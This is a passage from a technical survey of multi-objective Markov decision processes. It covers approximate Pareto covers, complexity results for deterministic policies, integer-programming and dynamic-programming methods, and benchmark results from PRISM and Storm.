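The converse is also true. If a mixture z covers x within ε, then w · x ≤ w · z + ε for every w, and at least one policy in the mixture scores at least as high as z on that weighted sum. The mixtures of a list therefore form an additive ε-cover exactly when, for every weighted sum, some policy in the list is within ε of optimal. Replacing the payoff with (1 + ε)yʲᵢ − xᵢ proves the multiplicative version, so the mixtures of a convex approximation set form a multiplicative cover.

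For additive covers, this leads to a simpler list of weights. Suppose the achievable values of each objective span a range of at most B. If two weight vectors differ by at most 1/N in each component, a policy optimal for one is within dB/N of optimal for the other. The program therefore only needs to try the weight vectors whose components are multiples of 1/N, where N is dB/ε rounded up. For the three-decision chain at ε = 1, N is 14, so the program solves 15 ordinary problems.

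The chain's two end points form a convex coverage set, so their mixtures cover the front with ε = 0. Without mixing, the two end points cover the eight deterministic points only if ε is at least 3, and the whole segment only if ε is at least 3.5.

### Goals in temporal logic

Much of the software for these problems comes from probabilistic model checking, in which engineers verify computer systems whose behaviour depends partly on chance. They often state their goals in temporal logic, a language for describing how a system behaves over time. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska et al., 2008) gives the example of a server with two clients, where the goal for each client is that every request eventually receives a response. A policy's value on each goal is the probability that the goal holds under that policy, and raising this probability for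 one client may lower it for the other.

Their algorithm reduces such goals to the problem of reaching certain states:

1. Extend each state with a record of the progress towards every goal.
2. For each set of goals, find states from which the controller can satisfy the whole set with probability 1. Give these states an exit to a new final state that stands for that set.
3. Treat each original goal as the aim of reaching any final state whose set includes it, and write a linear program for these aims.

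The variables are again visit counts, but without discounting, the expected number of visits to a state can be infinite. Etessami and colleagues avoid this by removing all states from which the process cannot reach any final state. They then apply the results of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis to compute an ε-cover in time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε. The time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the temporal-logic formulas, as it already can with a single formula.

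Temporal-logic goals can require memory as well as randomisation. Suppose that in state P the controller can either loop back to P or leave forever for state Q. The two goals are to visit P infinitely often and to visit Q infinitely often, each with positive probability. If a memoryless controller leaves with a fixed positive probability on each visit to P, it will almost surely leave eventually, and the first goal fails. If it never leaves, the second goal fails. A controller with memory can flip a fair coin on the first visit and follow the result from then on, which achieves each goal with probability 1/2.

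### Choosing weights as the front takes shape

Linear programs for multi-objective models become slow or run out of memory at sizes that model checkers routinely handle for one objective. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, therefore replaced them with weighted sums and value iteration. Value iteration starts with a rough estimate of each state's value and repeatedly updates it to the best available sum of the immediate reward and the expected estimate for the next state. Their program picks each new weight vector based on what it has found so far, rather than working through a fixed list.

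Each solved problem shows that the optimal policy's value vector is achievable and that no achievable vector has a higher weighted sum. In an example from the paper, the controller makes one choice, and the two objectives are the probabilities of reaching two states. One action gives (0.4, 0.6) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the target is (0.2, 0.7). With equal weights, an optimal policy gives (0.4, 0.6), which scores 0.5. The target scores 0.45, so it may be achievable, but (0.4, 0.6) does not meet it. The program next picks weights under which the target scores higher than this policy and finds (0.1, 0.9). An even lottery between the two policies gives (0.25, 0.75), which meets the target. A target of (0.4, 0.7) would have failed at the first step, because its score of 0.55 is higher than any policy can reach.

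To approximate a front with two objectives, the program optimises each objective separately and then looks for the largest gap. Between two neighbouring points, the limits from their weighted sums meet at a corner, which is as far as any undiscovered part of the front could lie from the known mixtures. The program picks weights to test that corner and stops when every corner is within a chosen distance of the mixtures, which then form an additive cover with that distance as the tolerance. The search resembles SPLIT, but the outer limits bound the remaining error. The chain takes three solutions: the two end points, and one with equal weights that shows that nothing lies beyond the segment between them.

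Forejt and colleagues compared their program with an earlier one based on linear programming. The table shows some of the results, with times in seconds. A single query maximises one objective under limits on the others.

| Model | Objectives | States | Single query, linear program | Single query, value iteration | Whole front | Problems solved for the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 2 | 61,017 | 144 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 3 |
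| Consensus protocol | 2 | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.83 | 3.44 | 3 |
| Team formation | 3 | 96,665 | 10.6 | 1.77 | 14.6 | 61 |
| Team formation | 3 | 907,993 | out of memory | 9.49 | 142 | 57 |
| Task scheduler | 2 | 31,965 | 59.2 | 6.10 | 8.08 | 10 |
| Task scheduler | 2 | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,939 | 5,362 | 10 |

In these rows, value iteration is from about six to more than a hundred times faster than linear programming, partly because the fronts needed few weight vectors, at most 11 in any test with two objectives. Etessami and colleagues prove that a front for two reachability goals can have n^Ω(log n) corners in a model with n states, so a small number of weight vectors is not guaranteed in general. Value iteration can also take exponential time in the worst case, so the faster method has no polynomial time bound.

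Value iteration also easily handles deadlines, such as reaching a state within 300 steps, by running for that many rounds. A linear program would need a separate copy of every state for each step.

The usual stopping rule also does not guarantee accuracy. Forejt and colleagues stopped when an update changed no value by more than 10⁻⁶. For example, a process might give a reward of 1 per step and end with probability 1/10,000 after each step. When the updates shrink to 10⁻⁶, the estimate is still about 0.01 too low, which is 10,000 times the threshold. The computed points and limits, and therefore the claimed tolerance, can then be slightly wrong.

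### Long-run averages

Chatterjee and colleagues left open whether a program can approximate the front in polynomial time when the objectives are long-run averages. They gave an example showing that the proof for discounted rewards does not carry over. The controller moves between two states, and staying in either one earns a reward of 1 per step for a different objective. Under any stationary policy, the two averages add up to 1. But a controller with memory can stay in each state for longer and longer stretches, so that the running average of each objective repeatedly comes close to 1. This policy has value (1, 1) if the long-run average is defined as the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, and (0, 0) if it is defined as the lowest such level.

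*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* covers both definitions and distinguishes between optimising the expected averages, for someone who runs many copies of a system, and maximising the probability that a single run's averages stay above given thresholds, for someone who runs it once. For expected averages, linear programs again give algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the model.

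*Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2020) extends the value-iteration approach to long-run averages. For each weight vector, the program first finds the groups of states in which the controller can stay forever and computes the best weighted average within each group. It then replaces each group with a single state that has an option to stay, which gives a reward equal to that average once. This leaves an ordinary total-reward problem, so the method can combine both kinds of objective. In one test, a controller manages a cluster of workstations that sometimes fail, trading off the long-run number of working machines against the total number of repair units it acquires.

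They compared their program with MultiGain, which uses linear programming. On a model with about 30,000 states and two objectives, their program took 3.7 seconds and MultiGain took 859 seconds. The largest model their program solved had about 10 million states and took 53 minutes.

More objectives were a greater obstacle than more states. In one family of models, a model with three objectives and 177 states took 1.2 seconds, one with four objectives and 945 states took 109 seconds, and one with five objectives and 4,833 states did not finish within two hours. Quatmann and Katoen attribute part of the slowdown to a simple implementation of the geometry, but the theoretical bounds also grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

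### PRISM and Storm

The two main free tools for this work are the model checkers PRISM and Storm. Forejt and colleagues built their program into PRISM, and Quatmann and Katoen theirs into Storm. By 2020 both tools offered linear programming as well as the iterative method for total rewards. Storm can also approximate the front for stationary deterministic policies, using the integer programs of Delgrange and colleagues.

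Storm's developers are still extending its multi-objective features. Version 1.12.0, released in March 2026, improved multi-objective model checking, and version 1.13.0 followed in May. For problems with one objective, *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026) compares the main algorithms on three sets of benchmarks. It recommends value iteration as a sensible default, particularly an "optimistic" variant that Quatmann and Katoen say has a guaranteed error bound.

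Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk address the accuracy problem for several objectives in *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026). According to RWTH Aachen's *1-2-3 Papers at Formal Methods 2026*, their tools compute approximations from above and below that converge to sound results.

Combining long-run averages with temporal-logic goals is harder, because the behaviour that gives the best average may violate a goal. Quatmann and Katoen's program did not support this combination. RWTH Aachen's *Paper at TACAS 2026* announces algorithms by Ide, Katoen, Mertens and Quatmann that decide whether any policy can meet a given set of such objectives.

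## How much harder is it when policies must be deterministic?

The difficulty depends mostly on whether the policy has memory. If a deterministic policy can depend only on the current state, computing a cover is NP-hard, even with two objectives and a very loose tolerance. If it can also depend on the past, an algorithm can compute a cover in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives, provided the rewards are not too large. The time bounds are too high for most models, though, and existing software uses integer programming instead.

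Deterministic policies can also be necessary or preferable outside medicine and product design. Chatterjee and colleagues mention circuits that cannot randomise because they have no source of random numbers. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, uses a self-driving car that changes lanes at random as an example of undesirable randomness. *Divide and Conquer* adds that it is easier to hold someone responsible for a decision if the same situation always leads to the same action.

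On the other hand, randomisation does little harm when a task is repeated many times, as on a busy server. A policy also needs to randomise in at most d − 1 states. An engineer who can accept randomisation avoids all the difficulties below.

### Meeting a target exactly

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2006 that deciding whether any stationary deterministic policy meets a given target vector is NP-complete. They reduce from subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to exactly p.

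Suppose a decision chain has rewards a₁, …, aₙ, which sum to S, and no terminal reward. The controller assigns each reward to one of two objectives, so the two totals add up to S. Let the target be (p, S − p). A policy that exceeds the target on one objective falls short on the other, so a policy meets it only if its first total is exactly p. Such a deterministic policy exists exactly when some subset of the rewards sums to p. With discount factor γ, dividing the i-th reward by γ^(i−1) gives the same totals.

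This shows that the problem is NP-hard. It is also in NP, because a policy lists one action per state and we can check it quickly by solving a system of linear equations for its value vector.

The hardness proof also applies to deterministic policies with memory, because the controller visits each state of the chain once and memory therefore doesn't help. But a policy with memory can be too long to write down and check, so Chatterjee and colleagues leave the exact complexity of that case open.

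Delgrange and colleagues give a version in which the objectives are the probabilities of reaching two target states. The process first jumps to one of n states, reaching state i with probability aᵢ/S, and the controller then picks a target, so the episode takes two steps. The large numbers now appear in the probabilities instead of the rewards, and the problem is just as hard.

### Why covers could still be easy

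A cover needs only a solver for the gap problem, which may fail to find a policy that barely meets the target. The hard instances above are trivial for such a solver. No policy can reach (1 + ε) times the target (p, S − p), because its totals would add up to (1 + ε)S. The solver can therefore always correctly report that no policy does.

Subset sum is also hard only when the numbers are large. A program can go through the numbers one at a time and keep a table of all the totals possible so far. The table has at most S + 1 entries, so this is fast if S is a few thousand but infeasible if the numbers have 60 digits. A planner who can tolerate a small relative error can first round large numbers to a coarser unit, which keeps the table short.

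Rounding does not help with a fixed additive tolerance. If all rewards in the chain are whole numbers and the tolerance is below 1, a policy covers a point on the front only if its value equals that point, so computing the cover would solve subset sum. An additive cover therefore needs a limit on the size of the rewards. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), McMahan and Zhu prove a related result for knapsack problems with negative weights. Finding a packing of optimal value is NP-hard even if the packing may exceed the weight limit by a fixed additive or relative tolerance.

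### The route through exact values

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis give a general way to turn such tables into covers when the objectives are linear in the solution, like the total length of a set of roads. An algorithm is pseudopolynomial if its running time is polynomial in the values of the input numbers rather than in their number of digits. If such an algorithm can decide whether some solution has exactly a given value, then an FPTAS exists for the cover.

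In *Polynomial Time Approximate Solutions to Markov Decision Processes with Many Objectives*, a student project at Berkeley, Foote and Chu tried this approach for stationary deterministic policies and gave two reasons why it fails. A policy's value is not a linear function of its choices of action, and the exact-value problem is itself hard. They show this hardness using the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a network has a route that visits every junction exactly once.

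Their process has a state for each junction and an action for each road, and every state also has an action that ends the process. Taking a road gives a reward of 1, and γ is 1/2. A stationary deterministic policy that returns to a junction must repeat the same loop forever, for a total discounted reward of 2. A policy that stops after visiting k different junctions gets less than 2, and its total determines k. With four junctions, a policy has a value of exactly 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 7/4 only if it visits all four.

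This proves that the exact-value problem is NP-hard. Foote and Chu claim that it is "strongly" NP-hard, which would also rule out a pseudopolynomial algorithm, but their argument has a gap. Although the rewards are all 0 or 1, the target for 60 junctions is (2⁵⁹ − 1)/2⁵⁸. A pseudopolynomial algorithm may take time proportional to 2⁵⁹ on such an input, so the proof does not exclude one. The argument works without discounting, because the target is then the number of roads on the route, 59, and any loop that gives rewards forever has an infinite total.

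Even a correct proof of strong hardness would rule out only this way of obtaining an FPTAS. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's condition is sufficient for an FPTAS but, as Foote and Chu themselves note, not necessary.

### Covers for stationary policies are hard

For stationary policies, the answer follows from a different problem about routes. Fortune, Hopcroft and Wyllie proved in 1980 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of one-way roads has a route from s to t that passes through a given junction v and visits no junction twice.

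Let the junctions again be states and the roads actions, with s as the starting state. The first objective gets a reward of 1 whenever the controller leaves v, and the second gets 1 when it arrives at t, where the process ends. A stationary deterministic policy that visits a junction twice never reaches t. Both totals are therefore positive only if the policy follows a route from s to t that passes through v and visits no junction twice.

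If such a route exists, every multiplicative cover must include a policy with two positive totals, however large ε is, because no multiple of zero is as large as a positive number. No policy has two positive totals if there is no such route. The route problem can therefore be solved by computing a cover and checking whether it contains such a policy. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm computes covers for stationary deterministic policies, and by the gap theorem the gap problem has no fully polynomial algorithm either.

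The argument does not depend on the zeros. It still works if we add a small enough reward to both objectives at every step, which makes all totals positive. It also works for additive covers. With n junctions and γ = 1 − 1/n, both totals on a suitable route are above 1/3, so a tolerance of 0.3 is still too small to hide the difference.

### What memory adds

The route problem is easy if the controller has one bit of memory. The controller takes any route to v, uses the bit to record that it has been there, and then takes any route to t. It may pass through the same junction twice and leave by a different road the second time. Requiring the policy to be stationary makes it much harder to find here, even though the requirement is meant to keep the policy simple.

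Memory can also improve the achievable values. In White's one-state example, a controller that alternates between the first two actions gets 3/(1 − γ²) on the first objective and 3γ/(1 − γ²) on the second, or about (15.8, 14.2) at γ = 0.9. Without memory, the controller would have to repeat one of the two actions forever and get (30, 0) or (0, 30).

With unlimited memory, a controller can reach every point on the segment between these two, but some points need a schedule that never repeats. Suppose the controller follows such a schedule for 33 steps and then always takes the first action. The rewards after step 33 are worth 30 × 0.9³³, or about 0.93, in total, so neither total changes by more than that. Schedules of 33 steps are therefore enough for an additive cover with a tolerance of 1.

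### Committing to future values

The route problem and White's example are easy to solve by hand. For general models, McMahan gives an FPTAS for finding deterministic policies with memory that maximise one expected total while keeping another, the cost, within a budget. The problem had been open for nearly 25 years, since Feinberg proved that solving it exactly is NP-hard.

A limit on expected cost is hard to handle because it links branches of the future that never occur together. A controller can take a high-cost action if it rains, provided its cost would have been low enough in dry weather. Ordinary backward induction chooses the best action in each state separately, so it cannot make this trade-off.

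McMahan's algorithm adds a number to each state, the expected reward that the controller still has to deliver from there. Suppose this demand is 5, and an action pays 1 now and then leads to one of two states with equal probability. The controller has to commit to demands v₁ and v₂ for those states such that

1 + (v₁ + v₂)/2 ≥ 5

It could choose 8 and 0, for example, or 4 and 4. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, so it has already computed the lowest cost of meeting each demand in each later state and can pick the action and the demands with the lowest expected cost. To carry out the policy, the controller only has to store the current demand and the time.

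This could be slow because there may be many possible demands and many ways to divide each one among the next states. Dividing a demand is a form of the knapsack problem. The algorithm goes through the next states one at a time, keeps track of the reward committed so far, and rounds this running total down to a multiple of a small unit δ. It rounds the demands the same way. With S states and H steps, the rounding errors add up to at most (H(S + 1) + 1)δ, so setting δ to ε/(H(S + 1) + 1) keeps the loss to at most ε.

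This gives an additive guarantee in time proportional to H⁵S⁴A/ε² for A actions and rewards between −1 and 1. If the rewards are non-negative, rounding them instead to powers of a fixed ratio gives a relative guarantee, and the time grows only logarithmically with the range of rewards. In both versions the policy stays strictly within the budget, because the algorithm rounds rewards but not costs.

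McMahan states the result for a single budget, but the same computation produces a cover. In the algorithm's table, the row for the starting state lists a low-cost policy for every rounded demand. For any deterministic policy with reward v and cost c, the entry for v rounded down has a cost of at most c and a reward of at least (1 − ε)v. The policies in this row therefore cover the whole deterministic front for two objectives, with no error in cost. The row can contain many more policies than necessary, but with two objectives the greedy method can shorten it.

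For an infinite discounted process, McMahan cuts off the future at a point where the remaining rewards are negligible. A free action must always be available, so that the controller cannot exceed its budget after the cut-off. The number of steps before the cut-off grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor very close to 1 makes the computation much longer.

### Three or more objectives

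With three objectives, the controller must meet limits on two of them while maximising the third. Finding any deterministic policy that meets both limits is already NP-hard, by the subset sum argument, so an efficient algorithm must be allowed to exceed them slightly.

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, does this by reversing the roles of reward and cost. The extra numbers attached to each state are now budgets, one for each objective that has a limit, and the algorithm rounds them up. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the limits and exceeds each limit by at most ε. For a fixed number of limits, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε if the costs are polynomially bounded.

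The table again contains a cover, because for every policy on the front, the entry for its rounded-up costs has at least as much reward and exceeds each of the policy's costs by at most ε. To cover rewards instead of costs, the planner reverses their signs. So for any fixed number of objectives, a program can compute in polynomial time an additive cover for deterministic policies with memory that is exact on one objective.

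The bound on the running time is very large. For m limits it is proportional to

H^(6m+1) · S^(4m+2) · A · (R/ε)^(3m)

where R is the range of the costs. With two limits, ten states, ten steps and a tolerance of a tenth of R, this comes to about 10²⁹ for each action. Actual running times may be far lower, but McMahan's experiments don't test this on a large multi-objective model. They use the knapsack problem, where the algorithm was faster than a textbook FPTAS and almost always stayed within the weight limit.

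McMahan also proves that finding a policy that satisfies all the limits within ε is NP-hard if the number of limits grows with the size of the model, even as slowly as a fixed root of that size.

For users who care about single runs, the algorithm can handle more than limits on expected costs. It also accepts a limit that must hold in every run, a limit that must hold at every moment of a run, or a cap on the probability of exceeding a limit. Users can combine these, for example by limiting a vehicle's average emissions and setting a fuel limit it must never exceed.

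### Forcing one action per state

The hardness result leaves exponential-time methods for stationary policies, so their practical use depends on how large a model they can handle. The simplest method is to evaluate every policy, but the models that Delgrange and colleagues tested often have more than 10^10,000 policies. They instead use a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving such programs is NP-complete, but commercial solvers such as Gurobi often handle large instances.

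In the discounted case, the program can start from the same visit counts x(s, a) as for randomised policies. It adds a variable z(s, a) for each state and action, which must be 0 or 1, and two constraints:

- Σₐ z(s, a) = 1 for every state s
- x(s, a) ≤ z(s, a)/(1 − γ) for every state s and action a

The first constraint makes the policy select exactly one action in each state. The second sets the count of every other action to zero. It does not restrict the selected action's count, because all the counts add up to 1/(1 − γ).

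If z may take fractional values, the program allows the same visit counts as the one for randomised policies. Its optimal value is therefore an upper limit on what a deterministic policy can achieve, and a solver can use that limit to rule out many combinations at once. In the three-decision chain, the linear program with a first total of at least 3.375 had the solution (3.375, 5.625). When z must take whole-number values, the best second total under the same constraint is 5, from the policy worth (4, 5).

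Delgrange and colleagues work without discounting, so they replace 1/(1 − γ) with a computed bound on the expected number of visits. They also give a second formulation, which computes the value of every state for every objective. It applies to more kinds of objectives but needs about d times as many variables. In their tests, the formulation with visit counts was faster on almost every model, and the second often ran out of time.

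Loops need special care when there is no discounting. If a policy stays in one state forever and collects no reward, the equation for that state's value v is v = v, which any number satisfies. The solver could therefore report a value that the policy never achieves. Delgrange and colleagues add further 0-or-1 variables that detect such loops and set the value of their states to zero.

### Dividing the space into achievable and unachievable regions

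Each integer program finds one policy. To approximate the whole front, Delgrange and colleagues start with a box that contains all possible value vectors and repeat these steps for every region that is still undecided:

1. Choose a weight vector and solve the integer program for the highest weighted sum within the region.
2. If there is no solution, mark the whole region as unachievable.
3. Otherwise, mark everything that the solution matches or beats as achievable, and everything in the region with a higher weighted sum as unachievable.
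4. Divide the rest into smaller regions, leaving out strips that are within the tolerance of what is already decided.

On the three-decision chain with equal weights, all eight policies tie at a total of 9. Suppose the solver returns (4, 5). No policy totals more than 9, so the remaining regions are those with more than 4 on the first objective or more than 5 on the second. If the next solution is (2, 7), a planner who allows mixtures already knows the front between the two points, because it is the segment joining them. With deterministic policies, the solver still has to search there, and it finds (3, 6) if the tolerance is small enough.

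Any two points that the method finds are at least the tolerance apart. If objective j has values between 0 and Uⱼ and its tolerance is εⱼ, the method finds at most

(U₁/ε₁) × (U₂/ε₂) × … × (U_d/ε_d)

points before it stops. At a tolerance of 1% of Uⱼ this allows 10,000 points for two objectives and a million for three. The number of points is therefore polynomial in 1/ε for fixed d, but each one requires solving an NP-hard problem.

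Delgrange and colleagues built the method into Storm and tested it on 13 benchmarks, most of them in two sizes, with a limit of two hours. The table shows some results, with times in seconds, for tolerances of 1% and 0.1% of each objective's range.

| Model | Objectives | States | Time at 1% | Points | Time at 0.1% | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 2 | 1,272 | 17 | 37 | 315 | 377 |
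| Power management | 2 | 1,696 | 82 | 30 | over 2 hours | – |
| Rover | 2 | about 20,000 | 110 | 47 | 417 | 251 |
| Drone | 2 | about 200,000 | 400 | 39 | 5,799 | 332 |
| Job scheduling | 3 | 117 | 2,042 | 76 | over 2 hours | – |
| Mutual exclusion | 3 | 1,795 | over 2 hours | – | over 2 hours | – |

At 1%, the program finished 22 of the 25 instances, and no two-objective front needed more than 52 points. At 0.1%, it finished only 12. The number of states predicts difficulty poorly. The drone model has more than 1,000 times as many states as the job-scheduling model, but at 1% it took a fifth of the time. A planner who runs out of time can still use the policies found so far, such as the 65 that Storm found for the mutual-exclusion model in two hours.

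Storm is more reliable when it marks points as achievable than when it marks regions as unachievable. Gurobi uses rounded arithmetic, so Storm recalculates each policy's values exactly before marking a point as achievable. It has no similar check that Gurobi's solution is optimal. If it isn't, Storm can mark a region as unachievable even though some policy reaches it.

### Adding a little memory

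The same software can search for policies with limited memory. Delgrange and colleagues build a larger model in which each state pairs an original state with one of K memory states, and each action also selects the next memory state. A stationary deterministic policy in the larger model is a deterministic policy with K memory states in the original one. The integer program is larger because the model has K times as many states and up to K times as many actions in each.

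In one example, a controller that waits k steps before switching to another action reaches the two targets with probabilities 0.5^k and 1 − 0.5^k. No deterministic policy with fewer than k memory states achieves these probabilities, so no fixed amount of memory is enough for every point on the front.

A small amount of memory can still help a lot. In a model of a polling system, deterministic policies with two memory states and a single switch from one to the other gave a noticeably better front than policies with no memory. They also did better than deterministic policies whose memory records only which targets have been reached, which is all the memory a randomised policy would need.

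## How can dynamic programming keep its sets of value vectors small?

The integer programs of Delgrange and colleagues find one policy at a time. Dynamic programming can instead build the whole front at once by storing a set of value vectors for each state. The exact sets can grow exponentially, so the program has to reduce them at each step by rounding the vectors or discarding those that another vector nearly matches. Each reduction adds a small error to the errors from earlier steps, so the planner has to choose the tolerance for a single step based on the total error allowed.

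### Value iteration on sets

D. J. White described the basic method in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state. White's version stores a set of vectors, which at first contains only the zero vector. To update the set of a state s, the program does the following:

1. For each action a, pick one vector vⱼ from the current set of each state j that a can lead to.
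2. Compute r(s, a) + γ Σⱼ T(s, a, j) vⱼ, where r(s, a) is the expected reward vector.
3. Repeat this for every possible combination of vectors, pool the results for all actions, and discard the dominated ones.

In the three-decision chain, each decision doubles the set of value vectors. The updates start from the final payment, (1, 1). The third decision assigns a reward of 4, so the first update gives its state the set {(1, 5), (5, 1)}. The second decision assigns a reward of 2, so the second update gives its state {(1, 7), (3, 5), (5, 3), (7, 1)}. The third update produces the eight vectors of the full front.

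Chance events also make the sets grow. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states, each with the set {(1, 5), (5, 1)}. Averaging one vector from each set gives (1, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 1). With k possible next states and m vectors in each set, there are m^k combinations.

If the process never ends, n updates count rewards from only the first n steps, so they can fail to eliminate some dominated policies. Suppose γ = 0.9, policy A gets (0, 10) immediately and nothing later, and policy B gets (1, 1) at first and (0, 1) at every later step. B is worth (1, 10) and dominates A, but B's second total is below 10 after any finite number of steps. White's method therefore needs an extra dominance test in the limit. This hardly matters for a cover, since keeping a dominated vector makes the list longer but leaves no gaps.

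### Policies that remember

White stated that the sets are the Pareto front for policies that depend only on the time and the current state. In *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, Mifrani (2023) showed that this is false. For example, suppose a coin toss sends the process to state H or state T, and both lead to the same third state, where the controller chooses between (1, 5) and (5, 1). H and T each have the set {(1, 5), (5, 1)}, so the set for the start includes the average of these two vectors, (3, 3). To achieve (3, 3), the controller must choose differently after H than after T, so it must remember the toss.

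Mifrani's own counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions. A search of all 64 policies without memory found six vectors on the front, but White's equations return 13. There are 16,384 policies that can remember which states they have visited, and their front consists of exactly those 13 vectors. Mifrani proves that White's equations always return the front of the policies with memory. Memory makes no difference to the front if transitions are deterministic or if there are at most two decisions.

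White's method is therefore correct for deterministic policies with memory but unreliable for policies without memory. An R package described in r-universe's *Solution Methods for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes this kind of dynamic programming and cites the correction.

### Rounding every component

Mandow and colleagues make one change to White's method. After each update, their program rounds every component to the nearest multiple of ε and then discards duplicates and dominated vectors. (Here ε is the rounding unit, which differs from the tolerance of the resulting cover.)

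With ε = 3, the first update of the chain gives (1, 5) and (5, 1), which round to (0, 6) and (6, 0). The second gives (0, 9), (3, 6), (6, 3) and (9, 0) after rounding. The third update moves a reward of only 1, which is too small to change any rounded vector, so the set stays at four vectors instead of growing to eight.

Rounding keeps the sets small because only a limited number of multiples of ε fit between the lowest and highest possible totals. If rewards vary over a range of R, the paper's bound for q objectives after n updates is

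[(Rn + 1)/ε]^(q−1)

vectors per state, by the same counting argument as for short exact fronts.

The formula can be too low, because repeated rounding can push totals outside the original range. Suppose each step gives a reward of 0.06 in one of two objectives, and ε = 0.1. Every 0.06 rounds up to 0.1, so after 100 steps the set has 101 vectors, while the formula's limit is 70. Extending the range by ε/2 per step at both ends corrects this and gives at most Rn/ε + n + 1 values per component.

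With discounting, the totals stay within a range of width (R + ε)/(1 − γ), however many updates the program makes. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, a set for two objectives therefore has at most 511 vectors. For three objectives, the limit is about 261,000.

### The error bound

Let ηᵢ be a bound on the error after i updates, so that for every vector v in an exact set, the rounded set for the same state has some w with w + ηᵢ ≥ v in every component. At the start both sets contain only zero, so η₀ = 0. Now take any vector in an exact set after the next update:

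v = r(s, a) + γ Σⱼ T(s, a, j) vⱼ

Replace each vⱼ with a rounded vector wⱼ that covers it within ηᵢ. The probabilities add up to 1, so the new total is at most γηᵢ below v in any component. Rounding can lower it by another ε/2. If the program then discards the result, it does so because another vector is at least as good. The error therefore satisfies

ηᵢ₊₁ = γηᵢ + ε/2

and adding up the contributions of all the updates gives

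ηᵢ = (ε/2)(1 + γ + … + γ^(i−1)) < ε/(2(1 − γ))

At γ = 0.9 the bound is 5ε, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires rounding to multiples of 0.02. At γ = 0.99 it requires rounding to multiples of 0.002. Without discounting, earlier errors do not shrink, so the bound after n updates is nε/2.

This bound compares the rounded sets with the exact sets for the same number of steps. In a process that never ends, stopping after n updates adds a second error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, 44 updates keep that error below 0.1 also, because the discounted rewards after step 44 total less than that.

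### From rounded vectors to real policies

The rounded set for the chain contains (0, 9), but no policy gets more than 8 on either objective. A cover must consist of achievable vectors, so the planner has to find a policy behind each rounded vector and evaluate it exactly. The vector (0, 9) stands for two policies, worth (1, 8) and (2, 7). Each of the other three rounded vectors also stands for two policies whose values differ by 1 in each objective. Whichever policy the planner keeps from each pair, the values of the four kept policies cover the front with an additive tolerance of 1.

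In general, a policy's true value can be ηᵢ below its rounded vector, which can itself be ηᵢ below the point it should cover. The policies are therefore guaranteed to cover the front only within twice the bound, or ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a cover with tolerance 0.1 needs rounding to 0.01 rather than 0.02.

A planner can also round down every time, as McMahan does. Each rounding can then lose up to ε, so the final tolerance is the same, but every policy achieves at least the values in its rounded vector. With either kind of rounding, the program must record which action and which next vectors produced each stored vector. The controller then tracks its current vector as it acts, which is the memory that Mifrani's result requires.

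### How well rounding works

Mandow and colleagues tested the method on a random version of Deep Sea Treasure, in which the submarine can only move right or down. When both moves are possible, it goes the intended way 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time. The table shows how many vectors the starting state had for maps with different numbers of columns. A dash means the run did not finish in 96 hours. The exact run for six columns was allowed to go past that limit and took 10 days.

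| Columns | Exact | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | 56 | 45 | 34 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,542 | 1,152 | 182 | 107 | 29 |
| 6 | 34,243 | 1,923 | 238 | 143 | 36 |
| 7 | – | – | 679 | 344 | 69 |
| 10 | – | – | – | 491 | 108 |

For six columns, rounding to 0.02 reduced the front from 34,243 vectors to 143. Hypervolume, the area between a front and a fixed reference point, was 252.6 for both sets. This is good evidence that the rounded front has nearly the right shape, but hypervolume also includes area from values that no policy achieves. With three columns, for example, rounding to 0.1 gave a hypervolume of 58.6, more than the exact front's 57.9.

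The paper's other quality measure, the additive tolerance at which a set covers a reference front, has a similar problem because the reference combines the best vectors from all the runs, including overstated ones. For six columns, the exact front scored 0.13 and the coarsest rounding 0.10, where lower is better. These scores do not measure how far the rounded sets are from the truth. Evaluating the policies and comparing their values with the exact front would have measured that.

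The second test was a pyramid-shaped problem on a square grid. The controller starts in one corner and stops when it reaches the diagonal opposite that corner, where it receives ten times its horizontal coordinate on one objective and ten times its vertical coordinate on the other. Each earlier step gives a reward of -1 on both objectives. Moves go in a random direction 5% of the time, so the controller can return to cells it has left, and so a single backward pass cannot solve the problem.

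This was much harder. Within 12 hours, the program solved the 3 × 3 grid at every precision tested, down to 0.005. It solved the 4 × 4 grid only at 0.1 and 1.0, and the 5 × 5 grid only at 1.0, with 19 vectors. The 5 × 5 run used 15 updates without discounting, so the bound allows an error of up to 7.5 on objectives whose final rewards range from 10 to 50.

This slowdown occurs despite the bound on set size, which limits only the vectors the program stores, not the combinations it has to form first. If a move can end in any of four cells and each has 74 vectors, a single action gives almost 30 million combinations. Handling the next states one at a time, as McMahan's algorithm does, would replace one huge combining step with several small ones, but the extra rounding would add to the error.

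### Pruning by a percentage

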